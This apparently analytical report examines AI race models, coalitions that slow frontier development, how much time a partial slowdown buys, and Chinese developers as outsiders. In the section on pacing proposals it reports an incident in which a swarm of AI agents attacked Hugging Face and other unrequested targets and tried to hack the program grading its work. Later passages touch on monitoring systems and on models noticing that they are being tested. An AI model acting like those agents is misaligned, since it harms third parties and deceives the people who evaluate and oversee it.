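| Members take every precaution, outsider takes none | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

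When the outsider responds in its own interest, it becomes more careful, because the members' restraint has raised its chance of winning and it now has more to lose from a disaster. It does so even with full enmity and without having promised anything. The 48 percent is also close to the 50 percent that the original formula gives if the four members merge into a single team.

The agreement achieves much less if the outsider doesn't respond. The members' caution then mostly helps the outsider win, and the chance of disaster falls only from 80 to 75 percent. If the outsider never takes precautions, the members' caution raises the risk. They always lose when they take every precaution, so disaster is certain. If they had kept their precautions at 0.20, they would have won 60 percent of the time and the chance of disaster would have been 88 percent.

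In this model, the coalition's value depends on whether the outsider understands the danger and has something to lose. A developer that thinks the risk is imaginary would behave more like the outsider in the last two rows of the table.

### Rivals that can watch and react

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster can occur only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge can handle, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

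The result depends on what the economists call the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the safe level. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start tied at the safe limit cannot keep up a slower pace indefinitely. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing is not. Between those values, either can be an equilibrium, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

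In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. A leader facing a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore races, although both firms would do better if they paced together.

The pacing pattern would not reassure a coalition at first, because a follower keeps going at top speed until it has caught up and only then slows down. Members that treated an outsider's first reaction as final would conclude that their restraint had failed. They would also have to give up their lead to find out whether the outsider would slow down, and in the model a leader whose technology is already far beyond the safe level prefers to keep racing.

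Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. With g at 0.9, the limits in the example drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms can hide their progress for six months and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed, a firm that breaks the pattern gains a lead worth three months of racing before its rival notices. As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. But a holdout has no duty to admit one, so members may learn about its progress only when it releases a model.

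Information therefore helps in this model but usually hurts in the Oxford one, where teams choose only once and learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners. When firms can react to each other, a firm that slows down needs its rival to see it. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, both firms can continue until disaster strikes if detection is slow enough. They do so in every equilibrium if each has too little trust that its rival is rational.

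A larger danger doesn't guarantee restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a two-player race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a disaster would hurt both players. The players deploy early however large the disaster would be. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a high enough hazard makes it worthwhile to slow down. Fear of a catastrophe seems to restrain a holdout if it can still avoid the catastrophe by waiting, but not if it expects a rival to cause one anyway.

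### The frustrated laggard

An outsider that trails the leaders can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states learning about a powerful technology. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, with some chance of moving up each period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. At level 3, the technology is safe. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing.

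If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, the laggard waits. The race then becomes more dangerous when the laggard catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, it gambles on a version it doesn't fully understand. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance at less risk. The paper proves this for certain ranges of the other values, and calculations suggest it holds more widely.

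A shrinking lead can therefore help or hurt a coalition. Slowing down might let a bitter rival catch up and so stop it from taking risks, but it might also bring a distant, harmless competitor close enough to compete.

Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety can increase risk. In one example with low enmity, both states use their most powerful versions when the chance of a disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard holds back, and above 20 percent the leader does too. A safety method that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to use their most powerful versions. A coalition could cause this kind of leakage by publishing a partial fix, though a method that removed most of the danger would still help.

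The version of the model with three states comes closest to a partial coalition. When enmity and the laggard's level of technology are both moderate, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than three equals or one leader with two laggards. But the two leaders still compete with each other, so the model does not cover what would happen if they agreed to slow down together.

Leaders may also be able to bargain over how a laggard reacts. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that a leader can sometimes get a laggard to give up one dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries. When the reward for being ahead is high, such a bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between them. A coalition with something valuable to offer could therefore sometimes lower λ by bargaining with outsiders.

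### Promises that depend on the other side

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies agreements directly. It uses a race from an earlier paper, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which two developers compete for a large prize. Acting safely costs money and takes longer, but a developer that cuts corners may lose everything in a disaster. Successful strategies spread because other developers copy them.

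If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome in the model depends on the risk of disaster. Above about 78 percent, developers choose safety without any agreement. Below about 33 percent, cutting corners is better for everyone in the model, because faster innovation outweighs the losses. Between those levels, developers would be better off if all of them were careful, but cutting corners still spreads.

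Han and colleagues then let the two developers promise to act safely. The promise takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that breaks it is slowed down as a penalty. Nobody penalises a developer that openly refuses to promise. In the middle zone, this leads to less unsafe behaviour than penalties without promises. When imposing a penalty hurts a developer almost as much as receiving one, some developers sign and then cheat.

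In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful strategy is to act safely with partners that promise to do the same and unsafely with those that don't. A developer that refuses to sign therefore gains no advantage over one using this strategy, which is one reason refusal doesn't spread. Reported safety is similar in a variant where players act safely without an agreement, so the threat to race against those that don't sign may not be essential.

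The result supports mutual promises among willing developers, but it is less informative about a coalition facing a holdout. In the model, developers meet in pairs, so a company can be careful with one rival and careless with another, but a real company trains one AI model and competes with everyone at once. If its promise lapses whenever it faces a rival that hasn't signed, a single important holdout could release every member from its promise. The authors expect the same broad lessons to hold with more players, but leave commitments among larger groups to future work.

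The model also assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. That is realistic for a product failure that ruins its maker, but not for a catastrophe that harms members and outsiders alike, in which case an outsider's recklessness is less tolerable.

### Measuring leakage for AI

None of these models represents a partial coalition, which needs several members bound by a promise and at least one outsider that can respond. They also leave out most of the ways developers depend on each other. Outsiders in the models do not learn from the leaders' published work, distil their products or compete with them for chips. If members train less and buy fewer chips, outsiders may get more chips or pay less for them, much as a country that burns less oil can make oil cheaper for its neighbours.

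A rough formula shows what researchers would have to measure:

λ = d × h + r

Here d is the share of the members' abandoned activity that moves to outsiders, h is how hazardous the outsiders' version is compared with the members', and r is the change in risk from outsiders speeding up or slowing down their own development, as a share of R. If 30 percent of the activity moves and the outsiders' version is twice as hazardous, the first part of λ is 0.6. If outsiders slow down because they have less to copy, r might be −0.2 and λ 0.4. If they speed up because they have extra revenue and a chance to take the lead, r might be 0.5 and λ 1.1. The same amount of activity moves in both cases, but the agreement reduces risk in the first and increases it in the second.

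The share of users who switch to another developer is probably the easiest to estimate. Companies sometimes raise prices, suffer outages, tighten their rules or withdraw from a country, and researchers could track where their users go afterward. Risky uses would need separate study, because attackers have more reason to switch models than the average customer.

Testers could estimate h by giving members' and outsiders' models the same dangerous requests and comparing how often each model complies and how useful its answers are. For accidents, they would need records of how many harmful actions each developer's agents take per hour of work, which outsiders may not share.

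The remaining term, r, is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe what an outsider would have done if members had not slowed down. The best evidence would come from a delay at the leading developer that was unrelated to the race, such as a late data centre or a lawsuit. Researchers could then check whether outsiders trained larger models or brought releases forward. An outsider that was already using all its chips couldn't have sped up much. If an outsider's progress slowed some months after the leader's, it had probably been relying on the leader's work.

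They would also have to keep watching for long enough to catch an outsider that slows down only after drawing level.

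## How much time a partial slowdown can buy

If only some AI developers slow down, they delay dangerous capabilities only until one of the others reaches them. The length of the delay depends on how far behind the others are and how fast they move. This became a practical question in September 2026, when the head of one leading company proposed a slowdown and the heads of three rivals backed the idea the same day.

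### The pacing proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months. Later that year, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* suggested a narrower scheme. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer, and then others, would pause related work until they had suitable safeguards.

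Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

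His plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would host embedded evaluators, as banks sometimes host their supervisors, to check that it keeps its safety promises. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify it. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

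Amodei concedes that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one was needed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. on 12 September, and an hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz added that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

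OpenAI had already slowed down on its own. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning training for its latest models. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026).

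In November Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a particular safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor what a model is thinking. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that this measure depends on how a model splits text into pieces called tokens, and that Anthropic's models split each word into more of them. Suppose a word has a total surprise of 3 units for each of two models. The model that splits it into two tokens scores 1.5 per token, while the one that splits it into three scores 1 and so looks closer to the limit. Measuring per word would remove that distortion, but developers would still have to agree on which text to use.

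Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws for companies at or near the frontier. They include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, under which a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

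### The limit set by the lead

A short formula makes Amodei's concession precise. Suppose a dangerous level of capability lies D months of normal progress ahead of the coalition, which slows to a fraction s of its normal speed. It reaches that level after D/s months. The nearest outsider is L months behind, so it has D + L months of progress to make. If it moves at speed r, it arrives after (D + L)/r months. (Here r is a speed, unlike the r in the leakage formula above.) Somebody therefore reaches the dangerous level after:

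min(D/s, (D + L)/r) months

The delay is this figure minus D, the number of months the coalition would have taken to reach the danger without a slowdown. In the table, the danger is 12 months away and the outsider is three months behind.

| Coalition's speed (s) | Outsider's speed (r) | Coalition arrives in month | Outsider arrives in month | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
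| 0.8 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 24 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 10 | −2 |

If the outsider keeps going at its normal speed, the coalition can delay the danger by at most three months, which is its whole lead. It does this by slowing to 0.8 of its normal speed, and the two developers then get there at the same time. To get there a month ahead, the coalition would have to limit the delay to two months. If it slows to half speed, the outsider overtakes it after six months. The danger then arrives no later than it would at 0.8, but it comes from a developer that has made no commitments.

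The coalition can gain more time if outsiders slow down too. Some outsiders rely on copying the leaders, and *America First* argues that pacing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere. If the outsider's speed falls to 0.75, the maximum delay rises to eight months. The coalition can get all eight by slowing to 0.6, so slowing further to 0.5 would again lose it the lead without adding any delay. But an outsider that could only copy would never overtake the coalition. It would catch up and then have to wait for the coalition's next advance, so if the coalition slowed to half speed, the delay would be a full 12 months.

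The last two rows show what happens if the slowdown encourages the outsider to speed up. If the outsider moves at 1.25 times its normal speed, it cancels the whole delay. At 1.5 times, the danger arrives two months sooner than if nobody had slowed down.

The same arithmetic explains why a coalition can buy more time than one company can. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei noted in his second essay that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and have seldom led China by more than six to twelve months. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. If it slows down alone, it can delay the danger by at most two months, and not at all if it isn't in the lead. If its American rivals join in, the nearest outsider is the Chinese developer, and the maximum delay rises to eight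 months. David Sacks, the former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. They could, but unless the other leading American companies joined them, those companies would gain most of the time that OpenAI and Anthropic gave up.

Amodei hopes for more time than this. He writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work. The next table shows how slowly outsiders would have to move to allow that much extra time, again assuming the danger is 12 months away.

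| Coalition's lead | Outsiders' speed for a one-year delay | Outsiders' speed for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 6 months | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 12 months | 1 | 0.67 |

The coalition would have to run at half its normal speed for the one-year delay and a third for the two-year delay. If the lead is at the top of Amodei's range, a one-year delay is just possible even if outsiders don't slow down, but it would use up the coalition's whole lead. A two-year delay is not possible unless outsiders slow down considerably, whether by agreement or because they lack chips or models to copy. Amodei says a coordinated strategy would give developers time without sacrificing America's lead. In this model, that is true only if outsiders also slow down, which is presumably why he wants to tighten controls on exports to China while seeking an agreement with it.

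Amodei's speed limit has the same problem. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow before the critical point. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is longer than the American lead over China has usually been. Both totals overstate the delay, because a company can keep using its older models to develop the next one while it waits. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who he thinks should stop, and Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the second essay he changed the 50 to 85.

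The formula also applies to mandatory limits on capability, like those Pachocki suggests. A coalition that stops at an agreed limit to wait for better monitoring has L months before an outsider moving at normal speed catches up.

### How long the lead is

Most estimates of the lag behind leading models concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2026 the best of them, GLM-5.2 from China's Zhipu, matched a closed OpenAI model that was 3.4 months older, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index.

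Other estimates are higher, partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions or very similar material, deliberately or by accident. Doing so narrows the measured gap without making their models much more capable.

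Estimates of the gap between open and closed models also depend on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* takes each open model that set a new record and counts the months since a closed model first reached the same score. These gaps range from 2.2 to 9.8 months. The widest is for DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, yet the comparison of 17 benchmarks finds the gap at its smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1. A single release can therefore change the estimate by months, though averages like Epoch AI's are steadier.

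These figures only approximate L in the formula. They compare open models with closed ones, but a holdout may keep its best model closed and a coalition member may publish its own. They also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released, which matters more during a slowdown. Anthropic, for example, recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for spotting misuse. If a company delays releases but keeps developing at the same speed, outsiders will seem to be catching up when they aren't. If it slows development but releases models sooner, the public gap may still look large while the real one shrinks.

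A lead on a general benchmark is also a poor measure of a lead in dangerous capability. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that an advantage in AI matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, such as carrying out cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or recover from, and that a single leaderboard position doesn't measure this.

Each danger therefore has its own D and L in the formula. Suppose outsiders are three months behind on general benchmarks but six months behind in cyberattacks. A coalition 12 months from a dangerous level of that skill could then slow to two-thirds of its normal speed and gain six months, rather than the three that the general lead would allow. The gap in a particular skill could also be smaller than the general one, since a developer that trails overall can concentrate on that skill.

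Some dangerous abilities are no longer limited to the leading developers' models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which a later Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. GLM-5.3 can help an attacker do this without matching the best closed models. Slowing the leaders won't delay an ability that an outsider's model already has, though it might delay more serious ones.

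A coalition can also lose its lead suddenly. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models, copy the secret methods behind them or distil them. In the example above, a theft in the first month would reduce L from three months to roughly zero and eliminate nearly all the time the coalition could hope to gain. A coalition may therefore do best to spend the first part of a slowdown on security, so that a theft doesn't cut the rest of it short.

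### A lead in computing power

Parrack thinks the usual estimates of the lead miss the larger American advantage, which is computing power. By his figures, the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers, but it doesn't speed up research in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast when two companies are equally capable.

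The words "equally capable" matter because a follower can keep pace with a better-equipped leader by learning from the leader's work, but it loses that help when it draws level. In the example with the coalition at half speed, the outsider catches up in month 6 with nine months of progress still to make. If it then advances on its own at 1/1.9, or 0.53, of the coalition's full speed, that progress takes 17 months. It arrives in month 23 instead of month 15, and the delay grows from three months to 11.

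Parrack proposes limiting the computing power that companies use for research while they keep selling their existing models. If he is right that a coalition can keep up with outsiders while using only part of its computing power for research, it can let its lead shrink without being overtaken.

The argument depends on China's computing power staying scarce and scattered. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and American companies could not, or if export controls failed. A pooled Chinese project with as much computing power as a leading American company would have no handicap after catching up, and the delay in the example would fall back to three months. The coalition would also have to notice in time that a rival had caught up, which is hard to judge from public models alone.

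### What the time is for

Developers have so far taken short pauses and described how they used them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used its pause to isolate programs that its models write, cut riskier work off from the internet and extend monitoring to more of its training. The new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the models it watches.

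Anthropic says its six-week delay helped it move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work from teams that make models more capable, and over 100 more are following.

These are useful results for a few weeks' work, but it is hard to know how much they reduce the risk, because a count of security issues doesn't show how serious each one is. OpenAI's August pause didn't prevent later setbacks, which Parrack says included another forced pause and a cancelled release. Working out how to make a very capable model reliably honest is also less predictable than fixing a computer network, and nobody knows whether it needs three more months or ten more years.

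A delay helps more if companies also move people and computing power into safety work. Suppose the necessary safeguards need 18 months of work at the present pace and the danger is 12 months away. A three-month delay alone leaves the safeguards three months late. Making safety work 20 percent faster, without a delay, cuts the 18 months to 15, which is also three months late. With both, the safeguards are ready just in time. Companies can do both by moving researchers from capability teams to safety teams, which tends to slow capabilities and speed up safety.

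During Anthropic's 14-day wait, its safety and security staff may use the new model, but staff working on more capable successors may not. The wait works partly by giving defenders two weeks with the best available tool before anyone uses it to build a stronger one. This holds even if the wait hardly changes when a dangerous model arrives.

Parrack suggests that a company working at a steadier pace might progress just as fast. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release, and a more careful company might have avoided these delays. That would reassure a coalition worried about its lead. But if the steadier pace didn't slow progress, it would reduce accidents along the way without postponing the danger.

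In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki says the best argument he knows for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. A slowdown that holds back such tools is worth less to defenders, but he doesn't accept the argument as a reason to race at all costs.

### Early months and late ones

If outsiders move at a constant speed, the coalition can gain the same three months by slowing to 0.8 from the start or by going at full speed for 11 months and then stopping for three. It should choose the schedule that provides the extra time when it is most useful.

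Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports late slowdowns. Researchers learn more about a dangerous system from a model that closely resembles it than from a much weaker one, and later models can do more of the safety work. When Anthropic searched for security issues, its models found a large share of them, and OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work.

A month of delay also matters more late in development if progress is speeding up. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At double speed, a three-month delay holds back as much progress as a six-month delay did before. But a company that doubles its speed and then slows by a fifth is still moving 1.6 times as fast as it was before the doubling.

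Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* reports good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but less certainty about how much that will accelerate capabilities.

A coalition that saves its delay for later may wait too long, because nobody knows when AI will reach the dangerous level. Suppose a coalition plans to stop after 11 months because it thinks the danger is 12 months away, but the danger is actually 10 months away. The coalition passes the dangerous level before it stops and gains no time. If it had slowed to 0.8 of full speed from the start, it would have reached that level after 12.5 months, a delay of 2.5 months. Uncertainty about the timing, Häggström's fog, is a good reason to slow early, even when delay would be more valuable later.

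Some safety methods may also become less effective as models improve. Pachocki expects current ways of auditing a model's alignment to degrade further, and models to become more aware that they are being tested. Later models may therefore be harder to study, even if they are the best subjects for research. Researchers therefore need some of the extra time earlier, to develop methods that will still work on those models.

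### Stored-up computing power

An old objection to pausing is that it may only postpone progress. During a pause, companies can keep buying chips and researchers can keep having ideas. When the pause ends, developers use what they have stored up and quickly return to where they would have been. People in the field call this an overhang.

Suppose a coalition pauses for three months at the start, then moves at 1.5 times its normal speed until it has made up the lost ground, which takes six months. By month 9 it is back on its old path, and it reaches the dangerous level in month 12, as if it had never paused. If it had started the same pause at month 11 instead, it would have had only one month of normal progress left, and even at 1.5 times normal speed it would have arrived about 2.7 months late. An overhang therefore cancels more of the delay from an early pause than from a late one.

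The faster progress after a pause may itself be dangerous. If a company's supply of chips doubles every year, its first model after a six-month pause could use about 40 percent more computing power than its last one. Without the pause, the company might have trained two models three months apart, each using about 19 percent more computing power than the one before. Researchers would have had a chance to study the first of these and notice a worrying new ability while it was still weak.

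How serious this overhang is depends on what the coalition slows down. A company that stops buying chips builds up less unused computing power than one that keeps buying them and leaves them idle. Parrack's plan lets companies keep using their chips to serve customers, which avoids the waste but not the overhang, because a company could switch those chips back to research when the limit ended. His reassurance about the lead relies on the coalition's ability to speed up again, but the computing power it would use to respond to a rival could also produce a sudden jump.

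A coalition can limit the jump by ending the slowdown gradually. If its members never exceed their normal speed after the three-month stop, they keep the whole three-month delay. But it is hardest to hold members to that limit when an outsider has just caught up, because that is when they will most want to use their reserves.

Another remedy is to end the slowdown when safety has improved enough, instead of on a set date. Amodei's proposed law would block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security, and Pachocki's limits would work similarly. A company with stored-up chips could then reach the next threshold quickly, but it couldn't go further until its safety and security caught up. The members would still have to decide what to do if an outsider reached the threshold first and kept going.

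## Whether Western commitments matter when Chinese developers stay outside

The most common objection to slowing down AI in the West is that Chinese developers would continue and take the lead. In June 2026, David Sacks warned that too much regulation could make America lose its advantage (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). When Amodei published his first pacing essay in September, Sacks and others in Silicon Valley replied that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Leavy (2026) made a similar case a few days later in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

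Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Chinese developers are close behind the American leaders.
2. They would not slow down if the Americans did.
3. If they overtook the Americans, the strategic or safety losses would be large.
4. American restraint would cause them to overtake.

The argument depends on all four claims. Someone who thinks each is 80 percent likely, independently of the others, should give the argument only a 41 percent chance of being right. That might still be enough to reject a slowdown if the losses would be terrible, but it is no reason to reject safeguards that don't slow anyone down.

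### How close Chinese developers are

The two sides hardly disagree about the American lead. In June Sacks put it at six to nine months, within Amodei's range, and some benchmarks suggest a smaller gap. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking.

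Chinese developers are much further behind in chips and data centres than in the models themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though counting methods vary. A developer whose models are only six months behind can therefore still lack the resources to take the lead.

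### What already binds Chinese developers

A company outside a Western agreement may still have safeguards. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect their data and systems, be open about what their models can and can't do, and study the safety of frontier AI. The Chinese commitments leave out the most demanding part of the Seoul text, a promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high.

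In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework much like those of Western companies. It has "yellow lines", at which a developer should add safeguards, and "red lines", which no model should cross. The laboratory tested Chinese and Western models and found that none had crossed a red line, though most had crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. The framework shows that Chinese researchers take the same dangers seriously. But it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and models have become far more capable since those tests.

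Chinese law is stricter than the voluntary Western agreements in some ways. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have also required labels on AI-made content, while American companies only promised the White House that they would develop such labels. But the 2023 rules mostly govern what a chatbot may say, and they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. A developer could therefore obey them while training a dangerous model for its own use.

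People outside China have little evidence about how Chinese developers handle the most severe risks. By late 2025, none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework it had promised. A company that tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, without publishing the results, is safer than one that doesn't test, but an American competitor can't tell them apart.

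### Whether they would slow down

None of these promises and laws limits how fast a Chinese company may improve its models. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody in China was having the kind of second thoughts American executives were having.

Chinese developers have not offered to slow AI development, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they would refuse to. The Western agreements don't limit the pace either, and most of the American executives who now favour limiting it did not a year earlier. No follower would be expected to offer a slowdown while American companies race ahead. Nobody has yet seen how Chinese developers would respond to a slowdown they could verify.

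The Chinese government could also order its companies to slow down, and it has at least shown an interest in the subject. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation on safety should exist alongside competition. According to another text from the center, neither country benefits if small groups or individuals gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. These arguments give China a reason to accept safeguards against misuse, but much less reason to accept a slowdown of equal length on both sides, which would let the United States keep its lead.

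Planners can therefore reasonably assume that Chinese developers would not choose to slow down, although having less to copy might still slow them.

### What the world would lose

Amodei agrees with Sacks that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and gives two reasons. Chinese projects might take risks with badly aligned AI that American companies try to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, China could use the technology to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

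Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a better model and military domination. A country that wants drones, for example, needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained military units as well as a better model. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that the Chinese state would keep control of it.

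The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei's two dangers arise in different outcomes. If developers can't control very advanced AI, it matters less who builds it first and more how careful they are. If they can control it, it matters a lot who they are. Someone unsure which is true can reasonably worry about both dangers, but should not count both losses in full.

Bauschard also argues that the race could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. In a 2025 report, FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. If so, a large American lead has its own dangers, and a slowdown that reduced it might make such an attack less likely. But a narrow lead might tempt both sides to rush. Bauschard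 shows that Amodei has not established how large the loss would be, but does not show that it would be small.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an American developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it is the first to reach the most dangerous systems, or 7 percent if it slows down and uses the time well. A Chinese developer that gets there first has a 12 percent chance. The slowdown raises the chance that the Chinese developer is first from 10 percent to 30 percent.

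The overall chance of disaster is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2 percent without the slowdown and 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 12 = 8.5 percent with it. The slowdown makes a disaster less likely even though it triples the chance of a Chinese lead. But these figures leave out the strategic loss from a Chinese lead. If a Chinese lead without a disaster is more than about a tenth as bad as a disaster, the slowdown does more harm than good.

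If Chinese developers depend so heavily on American ones that the slowdown raises their chance of being first to only 15 percent, the risk of disaster falls to about 7.8 percent. A Chinese lead would then have to be more than half as bad as a disaster to outweigh the benefit. People who agree about the danger from China can therefore disagree about pacing, depending on how much they think it would help Chinese developers get ahead.

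### Whether Chinese developers depend on American models

The best evidence that Chinese developers rely on American ones concerns distillation, or training on another model's outputs.

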